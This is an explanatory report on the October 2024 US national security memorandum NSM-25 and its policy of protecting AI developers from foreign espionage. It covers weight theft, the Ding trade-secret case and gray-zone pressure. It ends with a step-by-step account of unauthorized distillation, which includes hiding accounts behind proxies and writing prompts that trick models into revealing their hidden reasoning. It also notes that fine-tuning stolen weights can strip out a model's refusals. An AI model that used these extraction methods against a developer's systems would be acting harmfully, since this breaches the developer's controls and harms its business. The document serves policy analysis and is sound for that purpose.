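# The October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI and the protection of frontier AI developers from foreign espionage

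## What the memorandum was and why it was written

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive to US government agencies on artificial intelligence and national security. Much of the text concerns the government's own use of AI, but a short section, 3.2, made it US policy to protect the AI work of American companies, universities and research groups from foreign intelligence services. The companies with the most to lose are AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance.

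A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets those numbers through an enormous amount of computation. After that, anyone who has the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model. Copying the weights therefore gives a thief the finished product, unlike stealing the plans for a fighter aircraft, which would still have to be built. According to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the White House reasoned that American investment in frontier AI models, which may reach hundreds of billions of dollars, is hard to justify if Chinese spies can steal the results for almost nothing.

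Preventing such thefts is partly a job for counterintelligence, the work of detecting, understanding and stopping spying by foreign governments and their agents. Counterintelligence overlaps with cybersecurity but focuses on spies rather than computers. A firewall will not flag an engineer who has been recruited by a foreign service and logs in with a valid password. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Intelligence Community, 18 organisations that include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them, and the director's office (ODNI) received the main counterespionage tasks in section 3.2.

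### What a national security memorandum is

Presidents run the executive branch partly through written orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), directives on national security became an important source of policy after the Second World War, and their label has changed with each administration. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Donald Trump in his first term issued National Security Presidential Memoranda. Biden switched to "National Security Memoranda" in February 2021, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *Biden Aims for "Highest Standards of Transparency"*. Trump dropped Biden's label on the day he returned to office, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council*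 (2025). This is why the October 2024 memorandum is abbreviated NSM-25, while the one Trump later signed to replace it is NSPM-11.

A national security memorandum is an instruction from the president to subordinates. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), or NSM-25, is addressed to 26 government officials and no companies. The officials include the Vice President, the secretaries of the main departments, and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Some, such as the director of the National Science Foundation, have little to do with spying.

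A statute is passed by Congress, can impose duties and penalties on private companies, and cannot be cancelled by a later president alone. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service study, that an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke it. The same is true of presidential directives under other names. All of these directives remain in force after a change of president until someone revokes them.

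A national security memorandum is a type of presidential directive, which in practice differs from an executive order in how public it must be. *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (Aftergood, 2013) cites a 2000 Justice Department opinion that found no substantive difference in legal effect. An executive order must almost always appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before it has legal effect, but a president can keep a directive secret from the start and share it with only a few people. Biden published the main text of NSM-25 and classified an annex.

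A directive's reach therefore depends more on the legal power behind it than on its title. Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). It told the Commerce Department to make companies developing potentially dangerous general-purpose models report who held the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. This duty was only to report, but section 3.2 of NSM-25 places no comparable duty on companies and gives all its tasks to government bodies. Under the memorandum's closing provisions, agencies must carry it out within existing law and available funds. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court, so an AI developer that asked for government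 help and got none could not use it to sue.

### How Executive Order 14110 led to it

NSM-25 began as an assignment in Executive Order 14110. In section 4.8, Biden told his national security adviser and his deputy chief of staff for policy to oversee an interagency drafting process and submit a proposed memorandum within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. He signed the final text 90 days after that date. The deadline applied only to the draft, so the gap does not by itself show that anyone was late.

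Section 4.8 required the memorandum to guide the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community in adopting AI, with safeguards for uses that might affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum also had to direct action against adversaries who might use AI to threaten the United States or its allies. Neither instruction mentions the theft of AI from American companies. Theft is a different problem from hostile use, because a rival could steal a model and use it only in its own factories, or build a dangerous one without stealing anything.

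The drafters did have some discretion, since section 4.8 also referred broadly to the national security risks and potential benefits of AI, and other parts of the executive order already touched on theft. Besides the reporting rule on weights, section 5.2 gave the Department of Homeland Security a programme against AI-related intellectual property theft, with staff to collect reports, investigate cases that bore on national security and advise companies. The executive order thus made theft a matter for Commerce and Homeland Security. NSM-25 added the intelligence agencies, which the wording of section 4.8 did not require.

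### What it contained

The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long by CSIS's count and has three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build international rules for AI with allies. Section 3, which serves the first objective, covers skilled immigration and computing power, foreign intelligence threats (section 3.2, about 400 words long), and voluntary safety testing of frontier AI models. Section 4 covers the government's own use of AI. A companion document released the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, sets detailed rules for agencies, including a ban on taking humans out of decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, the framework was kept separate partly so that officials could amend it more easily.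 A White House official told reporters the day before the release that the classified annex "primarily addresses adversary threats".

The classified annex makes any judgment of NSM-25 a little uncertain. According to the published text, the annex covers sensitive national security issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. It may also contain instructions on countering espionage against AI developers that go further than section 3.2. It could hardly impose a general legal duty on developers, though, because companies cannot comply with a rule they are not allowed to read.

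### The situation it answered

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on the day it was released. He said AI differed from earlier technologies in three ways, one of which was that it was moving faster. He gave the example of protein structures. By 2018 scientists had worked out around 150,000, largely by hand, and by 2022 Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions of proteins.

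The future of the technology was also uncertain. Sullivan said that some experts he had met expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially and perhaps transform the world by the end of the decade. Others thought that progress had levelled off or soon would, and that the main task was applying existing systems. He did not take a side, and said that the government had to be ready for the full range of outcomes.

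This disagreement matters a lot for a policy against espionage, although Sullivan did not make the connection. If capabilities compound, a rival that copies a leading model could gain years and use the stolen model to help build the next one. If progress flattens, competitors will soon catch up by ordinary means, and a stolen model would be much less useful. Section 3.2 makes most sense as a precaution in case capabilities compound.

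The third difference was that private companies had made most of the recent progress in AI, whereas government money and government buyers had shaped nuclear physics, space flight, personal computing and the internet. Sullivan welcomed this, partly because taxpayers did not have to cover the full cost of training. But it also gave the government less control over AI secrets. When the state owns a weapon design, it can classify it, decide who may see it and prosecute anyone who leaks it. The weights of a frontier AI model belong to a company, which chooses its own staff and security and how much to spend on each. Officials can warn and assist the company, but they need legal authority to compel it.

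NSM-25 emphasized assistance to AI companies over binding requirements. On the call with reporters, one asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. The official replied that Congress had a number of proposals before it, and that the memorandum's emphasis was on "making commitments ourselves as a government". The question was about safety in general, not theft, but the answer applies equally well to section 3.2.

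Sullivan said that competitors had repeatedly turned to theft and espionage, but he spent more time on the danger that the United States would have the best models and use them too slowly. This was his larger worry, that the country would lose with the best team because, as he put it, "we didn't put it on the field". The two worries conflict to some extent, because wider use of a model inside government means more copies, more contractors and more people with access, all of which a foreign service can target.

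### The Cold War comparison

US officials told CSIS that early strategy documents on nuclear and space technology had directly inspired NSM-25. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, an April 1950 report to President Harry Truman. Truman had ordered a review of national security policy that January, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and Mao Zedong's communists took power in China. In response, a group under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, called for a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength. In both cases officials thought that a new technology had changed the contest with a rival power, and they wanted one document to set the whole government in the same direction.

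CSIS itself called the analogy with NSC-68 imperfect, because NSM-25 does not advocate a massive arms build-up. Of the other reasons to doubt it, the most important is probably money. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, Truman disliked the likely cost and asked for another study, and the report might have come to nothing had North Korea not invaded the South in June 1950. He had proposed $13 billion of defence spending for the 1951 fiscal year, but the country spent $58 billion. NSM-25 came with no new money, and Sullivan complained in his speech that federal funding for non-defence research had fallen significantly that year.

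The two documents also had different readers. NSC-68 was a secret paper for top government officials, and the copy in Air Force Magazine's *NSC-68* (2004) carries a declassification date of 27 February 1975, almost 25 years after Nitze's group finished it. Most of NSM-25 was public within hours, and CSIS counted American AI companies, allies and rivals among its intended readers. Truman's government owned the bombs that Nitze wanted more of, while Biden's owned none of the frontier AI models that section 3.2 was meant to keep foreign actors from obtaining.

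NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, whereas NSC-68 set the basic guidelines of American policy for about four decades. Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after signing NSM-25. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that same day, according to the legal publisher Counsel Stack, but NSM-25 was a separate directive and stayed in force. The new administration inherited every dated task in section 3.2, because the earliest deadline, for a review of intelligence priorities, fell on 22 January. Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 and the guidance that went with it.

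## What the memorandum protected and on what grounds

Section 3.2 of NSM-25 covers "AI intellectual property and related infrastructure", a broad phrase that Biden did not define. In section 7 he defined three narrower terms, "frontier AI model", "critical technical artifacts" and "AI security", but only "critical technical artifacts" appears in section 3.2.

### The definitions in section 7

Biden's memorandum defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks used to compare models) or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. A model therefore qualifies by how well it performs relative to other models, regardless of its size, its cost or the harm it could do.

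The memorandum's provisions on espionage were not limited to frontier AI models. Section 3.2 refers to the American "AI ecosystem" and to "powerful AI systems", but never to frontier AI models. Its protective policy therefore also covered a start-up selling face-recognition software or a university group with a small language model. CSIS described the memorandum as "squarely concerned" with frontier AI models, unlike earlier policy, which had focused on narrower systems such as face recognition. That is true of most of the document. Whether a model was at the frontier mattered for the safety tests in section 3.3 and for the government's own use of AI in section 4.

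The memorandum defines a critical technical artifact as information that would "substantially lower the costs" of recreating, attaining or using a model's capabilities if someone other than the developer had it. Such information usually relates to one model or a group of related models. Training data and code would help a thief recreate a model by training a copy, while weights would let the thief attain its capabilities without any training. Software that lets a large model run on fewer chips would lower the cost of using it. With today's methods, weights qualify, and the associated training data and code qualify "in some cases". According to the memorandum, future methods may rely on different artifacts, so the definition depends on how much a thief would save rather than on a fixed list.

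The memorandum defines AI security as practices that protect AI systems, including their training data, models and abilities, from attack, theft and damage. The definition doesn't specify how much protection is needed, so a password and a guarded vault both qualify. Trump's NSPM-11, which the White House published in June 2026, kept the term but redefined it around the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. It left out the other two definitions. Section 4(c) of the directive refers to "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" without explaining which ones those are.

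### Sorting one developer's holdings

Suppose a company has just finished training a frontier AI model, and a foreign intelligence service wants six things the company owns. The table applies the definition to each.

| Holding | Where it falls | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Critical technical artifact | Section 7 lists them outright |
| Training code | Artifact in some cases | Whether it would let a thief repeat this training run |
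| Training data | Artifact in some cases | Whether it was costly to collect or write |
| A trick that makes training cheaper | Probably other protected intellectual property | It works for any model |
| Chip designs | Other protected intellectual property | They belong to no particular model |
| Logs of the model's outputs | Doubtful | They can train a rival model, but customers already receive such outputs |

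Whether stolen data would "substantially" lower a rival's costs depends on the data. If the company began with a public crawl of the web, a thief could collect much the same material without spying. If it also paid chemists to write 50,000 worked solutions, stealing those would save a rival a good deal of money and time. Code varies in the same way, from routine software for loading files to a full record of the settings that made the training run succeed. Even with the best code and data, a thief would still have to pay for the computation to train a model, which stealing the weights would avoid.

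A training trick that cuts the computation needed by, say, 30 per cent is harder to classify. It is not specific to one model, but the definition says only that critical technical artifacts "usually" are. In section 3.2(d), Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to several kinds of proprietary information. The section lists algorithmic improvements and hardware advances alongside critical technical artifacts, which suggests that they were meant as separate categories. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, read the term more broadly. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), comments published the day after the memorandum, she welcomed it because it would also include AI algorithms. The definition's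 wording makes that doubtful for a general method, though a recipe for one particular model could qualify. The trick may also be worth more than the weights in the long run, because a stolen model ages as better ones appear, while the trick would make each of the thief's own models cheaper to train.

In 2022, according to press reports cited by CSIS, criminals broke into the chip designer Nvidia and took information about its graphics cards, source code for an AI rendering system called DLSS, and the login details of more than 71,000 employees. The card designs would count as other protected intellectual property, and section 3.2(b) covers semiconductor design as a closely related sector. The source code would be a critical technical artifact only if it substantially cut the cost of reproducing the model inside DLSS. The login details fit neither category, although a spy could have used them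 to reach material in both.

Logs of outputs are the most awkward case because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Next Web explained that a distiller sends a frontier AI model thousands or millions of carefully built queries and uses the responses to train a cheaper model that approximates the original. The company's logs would give a rival this material without the need to send queries, and they relate to a single model, so a large archive seems to meet the test. But the company sells such answers to customers every day, and a distiller who pays for an account has not broken into anything. Biden's definition mentions weights, data and code but not outputs, while Trump's NSPM-11 mentions "malicious distillation attacks".

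These distinctions had little practical effect. The memorandum set no higher standard of security for critical technical artifacts than for anything else. CFIUS was to consider access to algorithmic improvements and chip designs as well as to model weights. Section 3.2(c) directed the government to "guard against these risks" but did not specify how developers should store anything.

### A lead in foundational capabilities

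The protection was meant "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities" (section 3.2(a)). Section 7 does not define that phrase, but the memorandum refers elsewhere to the foundational capabilities "that power AI development", and section 3.1 is about skilled people and computing power. The lead is therefore mostly in the ability to make AI, which is broader than having the best model at a given moment.

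Section 3(a) says that such a lead makes military and intelligence applications possible, brings economic growth and helps the country avoid strategic surprise. It also lists benefits for the rest of the world, such as allowing like-minded countries to work together to reduce the risk of AI accidents and misuse. Officials put the military and diplomatic side first when they presented the policy. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) gave as the "fundamental premise" that advances at the frontier would soon matter greatly for national security and foreign policy. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official said that frontier AI was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024),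 Sullivan said that the AI companies, by virtue of being American, had given the country "a real national security lead".

The memorandum argues that the United States leads in AI and gains military and economic benefits from that lead. It adds that foreign states want to take what American developers have made and use it for their own national security, and that each successful theft narrows the lead, so the government should help prevent theft. This argument does not require showing that a particular model is dangerous, so a model that is good at designing batteries or reading contracts is covered on the same terms as one that can write attack software.

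This is a reasonable basis for countering espionage. American trade-secret law works similarly, since a prosecutor must show that a stolen secret has economic value but not that it could hurt anyone. But the military half of the argument rested on a forecast. Sam Bresnick, writing in *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the memorandum did not specify any military applications that the most advanced systems would make possible. He saw clear potential in decision-making and logistics but thought it largely unproven. He still thought the administration was right to worry that AI could help China's military make decisions faster.

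The CNAS comments include two arguments for concentrating on the theft of models. Egan's argument is about computing power. The United States had limited China's access to advanced chips, partly to keep China from training models as good as American ones. Egan argued that the American lead in computing power would be "rendered moot" if adversaries could skip the costly training by stealing the models. The argument seems right about training but a little too strong overall. A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model, so a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies. The thief also has to steal again when the next model comes out. Theft would still cancel a large part of what the chip controls were meant to achieve.

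Bill Drexel, also of CNAS, pointed out that frontier AI models take massive amounts of time, energy and capital to build but "can be easily stored, transported, and stolen". A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Because weights are easy to steal and give the thief a finished product, they deserve different treatment from most other trade secrets, whether or not the model is dangerous.

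The harm a theft would do to the United States depends on the size of its lead. Paul Scharre of CNAS thought the memorandum was "perhaps being charitable" about that lead. He noted that many capable models were free to download and that the best American developers might be only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors. The Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI. On those figures, a stolen model would save China two years at most, and American forces would not have been using the best models during those two years anyway. Scharre was arguing for faster adoption, but his figures also weaken the claim that secrecy alone preserves a military advantage.

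After NSM-25 had gone, Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) made much the same argument, that American AI research is valuable to foreign adversaries because it lets them close gaps without the cost and time of development. The article covered a July 2026 hearing at which Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies".

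### Safety tests with no link to theft

Section 3.3 of NSM-25 addresses the dangers of AI models. Biden told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models before and after their public release. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the institute was to seek early tests of at least two models. The tests would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The NSA was to develop classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats.

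If a test went badly, the institute would pass its findings and any suggested remedies to the developer and the national security adviser. Section 3.3 did not require the developer to act on them or to guard the weights more closely. Section 3.2 did not require ODNI to use the results when deciding which companies needed help against spies.

The Energy Department had to report to the president at least once a year on its tests of AI models for nuclear risks and advise whether corrective action was necessary. That action could include steps to prevent the disclosure of restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which controls information about nuclear weapons design. If a model produced such information, its developer might face legal limits, but those would come from the 1954 statute, and there was no equivalent for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

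Theft makes a dangerous model more dangerous. A developer can train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and can close the accounts of people who keep asking, but someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. The Energy Department's tests were supposed to cover this possibility by including models changed by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) as well as unmodified ones. The government was therefore planning to collect some of the evidence it would need to work out which thefts would be worst, but the memorandum did not direct anyone to use it that way.

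The memorandum had a suitable term available, "dual-use foundation model", because section 7 carried over the definitions in Executive Order 14110. The term means, roughly, a large and broadly capable model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. It appears in section 3.3 but not in section 3.2.

### What a moving standard leaves open

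The standard "near the cutting-edge" is relative, so nobody has to keep updating it. Executive Order 14110 had used a number for its reporting rule, which generally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations until Commerce set other conditions. Caleb Withers of CNAS expected that by 2030 developers would train models with at least 10,000 times the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-4. A fixed number that only the largest models exceed in one year may therefore cover many ordinary ones a few years later. The relative standard also suits Sullivan's view that policy had to work whether AI progress sped up or levelled off.

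But under this standard, a model that was at the frontier in October 2024 stops being a frontier AI model once enough others have passed it. If it could help someone make a pathogen in 2024, it still can, so its theft would matter just as much for public safety even though it would matter less for the American lead.

Applying the definition also depends on outsiders being able to see how good a model is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that the real risk is the theft of models that companies are still developing or using internally. An unreleased model can meet the definition, since the benchmarks are public even if the scores are not, but officials would know that it did only if the developer told them. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 might have given them this information,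 but it ended with the order.

A bigger difficulty is that the public text of NSM-25 gives no way to decide which frontier developer to protect first. If ODNI had enough staff to help only one company in a given month, it might have to choose between the developer with the best benchmark scores and one that is six months behind but whose model did alarmingly well on biological tests. Preserving the national lead would favour the first, while preventing disaster would favour the second. The classified annex may have contained more useful guidance.

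*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, notes that the government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, and that AI has no agreed equivalent. Under the proposal, federal agencies would have six months to set hazard levels for AI that cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would match each level to a set of protections.

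There are good defences of NSM-25 here. A threshold is most useful when crossing it obliges someone to do something, and section 3.2 imposed no duties on developers. Agencies that are only offering help can reasonably use their judgment. The tests were also immature. Biden asked both the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department to report on whether their testing methods were adequate, which suggests he was not sure they were, and basing a legal duty on them in 2024 would have been risky. Finally, a scale based only on danger would put a harmless but very valuable model at the bottom, which would not suit a policy about national advantage.

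These defences explain why the memorandum had no threshold. But section 3.2 still gave no guidance to an official who later wanted to require stronger security on when it should begin or which companies should go first.

### Strategically vital, but not called national assets

Some early readers thought NSM-25 used stronger language than it did. *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie 2024) reported that the memorandum frames private-sector advances as national assets. Emelia Probasco of CSET wrote that the government "sees AI companies as a strategic asset that should be protected". Both are fair readings of the policy, but neither phrase is in the public text. The word "assets" occurs there three times, referring to resources for researchers, infrastructure such as power generation, and AI-enabled assets that the United States might share with allies.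 The fact sheet speaks of helping AI developers keep "their inventions secure", which treats the inventions as the developers' own.

Later writers used less guarded language. In 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, published as *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, former official David Feith called the capabilities held by AI developers "strategic national assets". *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) uses the same phrase to describe how people now view advanced AI systems.

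People who call something a national asset often go on to ask what its owner owes the nation. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) compared companies working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories. It criticised a proposal to regulate AI developers mainly through transparency, arguing that this would be useless against Chinese espionage and sabotage. The comparison implies much more than government assistance, because the owner of a private nuclear power plant in the United States needs a federal licence and has to meet federal security rules to keep it.

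## How foreign actors obtain American AI technology

In section 3.2(a) of NSM-25, Biden listed four methods that rival states had used to collect American scientific knowledge: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage. Section 3.2(c) added "gray-zone" methods, meaning pressure that stays short of open hostility and often breaks no law, such as rules that make a company transfer its technology or keep data inside a country. Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain the results of American AI work. The public text contains no example of a theft from an AI developer, and the list was a forecast based on what spies had done to other industries.

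### Research partners and investors

A research collaboration gives an outsider a legitimate reason to have access to a developer's work. A visiting scholar on a joint project may get an account on the developer's computers, read results months before publication and hear engineers discuss which experiments failed. Knowing what failed is very useful to a rival because published papers mostly describe what worked. A partner would rarely get access to the weights of a frontier AI model, but could take home code, training methods and the names of people worth recruiting.

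There is no well-documented public case of a foreign government obtaining a frontier developer's secrets through collaboration. Biden also wanted more collaboration, and in section 3.1 he told three departments to help bring foreign AI experts to the United States, with appropriate vetting. He told the National Science Foundation to share computing resources with researchers, including "trusted international collaborators". The American AI industry depends heavily on people born abroad, so shutting them out would probably do more harm than good. But working with them means officials must distinguish useful partners from harmful ones, often before they have done anything wrong.

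Foreign actors can gain access to American AI technology by investing in start-ups. Before buying a stake, investors may inspect a company's code, contracts and technical plans, which competitors cannot ask to see, and afterwards they may get a board seat or regular reports. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review some of these deals. The largest developers have many investors to choose from, so this method probably works better against small companies that are short of money.

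In the best-documented case involving an investor, the money went to a Chinese company that hoped to reproduce American technology. The Wire China (2026) described how Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, pitched a start-up in Beijing in November 2023 at the Demo Day of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. The US State Department later said that MiraclePlus had given seed capital in exchange for a stake in Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A review of foreign investment in the United States would not have caught the deal because the company was Chinese.

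In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. The department did not have to prove this to a jury first.

### Insiders and the Ding case

An insider already has a badge, a password and a reason to open the files, but what they can take depends mostly on their job. An engineer who runs the training computers may never see a model's weights, while someone who prepares models for release may handle them every week.

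Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in May 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

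The files described hardware and software for training and running large models. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data quickly between them. None of the secrets the Justice Department described were model weights. A company with these files would still have needed to make or buy the chips, collect the data and train a model, though it could have avoided years of expensive engineering mistakes. According to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, some of the blueprints were supposed to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. They would therefore have been valuable secrets even without any contest with China.

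A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, seven months before Biden signed NSM-25. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

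Theft of trade secrets needs no foreign connection, but economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported, so prosecutors had to prove Ding's intent or knowledge but not that he took orders from China. They pointed to his application to a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing power. They also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled bodies with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

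In June 2026, Judge Chhabria denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial but postponed the question of state benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. He found that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

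The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count had carried up to 10 years in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal, and MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

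The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says "the government proved a theft and did not prove a state". This matters for judging NSM-25, whose section 3.2 is about foreign intelligence threats, because the clearest case of AI theft from an American developer is now, in law, the case of an employee stealing for his own business. Feith cited the jury's espionage verdict as a warning in his testimony to Congress, but his practical point does not depend on that verdict. Ding took files for about 11 months and still had his job eight months after that, and a trained spy could presumably have done at least as well.

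As in the previous trial, prosecutors had more success proving theft than proving their broader allegations in an older and larger case against the Chinese technology company Huawei. On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei of bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, according to Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026). Huawei's lawyer said the racketeering count was the only one that joined all the allegations together. The company will appeal its convictions. The case was not about AI models, and one allegation concerned a person who secretly photographed circuits in a rival's booth at a Chicago trade show.

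### Cyber espionage and the weights

A state hacker usually begins with something small, such as a convincing email, a reused password or a contractor's neglected laptop. The hacker then looks for accounts with wider access until one of them reaches the servers that hold the model's weights. A developer cannot keep the weights on one isolated machine, because it has to load copies onto many machines, often in another company's data centres, to answer its customers. Finally, the hacker has to get the file out. Sending a terabyte at 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections, takes a little over nine days.

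Hacking a developer to steal model weights could yield more than any other method, since the hacker may also find code and data nearby. It would also be the hardest method for an outsider to notice, because the developer would still have its own copy of the weights.

In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ carried out the best-known break-in at a company central to AI, stealing the Nvidia card designs, source code and employee logins described earlier. Nvidia designs the chips on which most frontier AI models run, and it had far more money for security than most start-ups. A patient intelligence service could probably get further than Lapsus$ did, but the Nvidia case is not evidence that any state has done so.

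As of early December 2026, no government, court or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier AI model. Even Feith, who was trying to persuade Congress that the danger was serious, mentioned a stolen model only in the imagined Taiwan crisis that opened his testimony. The actual incidents he described at AI developers were the Ding case and distillation.

A theft of model weights might never become public. An intelligence agency that discovered one might keep it secret to protect its sources, a developer might prefer not to tell its customers, and the thief could run the model privately without releasing it. However, Chinese AI companies have gone to great trouble to collect the outputs of American models, which would make little sense if they already had the weights. This is some evidence that the companies do not have them, but weaker evidence that the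 Ministry of State Security does not, since it might not share what it steals.

### Gray-zone pressure

A government that controls a large market can require foreign companies to share technology in order to sell there. It may require a company to form a joint venture with a local firm, show its source code to a regulator or license its methods to a local manufacturer. The company agrees because it wants the sales, so there is no theft to prosecute.

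Data localisation rules require a company to keep certain data, such as residents' personal records, on servers inside the country. This puts most businesses' customer data within reach of the local police and intelligence services, and it can also expose an AI developer's model. If customers' questions may not leave the country, the developer has to answer them from computers inside it, and those computers need a copy of the model's weights. The state could then obtain the weights through a court order, a raid or a cooperative local partner, without having to hack the developer.

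Foreign data laws could plausibly expose American AI technology, but there is no well-documented case involving a frontier developer. American developers restrict access to their leading models from China, so Beijing has little leverage over them. Such laws would matter more in countries where developers want to sell and are willing to build data centres to do so. Even a friendly government's data law might give a third country's spies an opening, because it adds another site to guard.

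### Distillation, step by step

Section 3.2 does not name distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, for example to make a smaller version that is cheaper to run. A rival can also distill a developer's model without permission.

1. The rival gets access. Developers limit how much each account may ask, so it needs a lot of accounts. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Chinese companies go through developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".
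2. Its engineers write questions that exercise the ability they want, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software.
3. They collect the answers and, where they can, the model's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning is more useful than a bare answer because it shows the student model how to get there. Many developers hide some of it, so distillers look for prompts that trick the model into revealing it.
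4. They remove bad answers. They also check whether the developer has noticed them and begun to send back spoiled ones.
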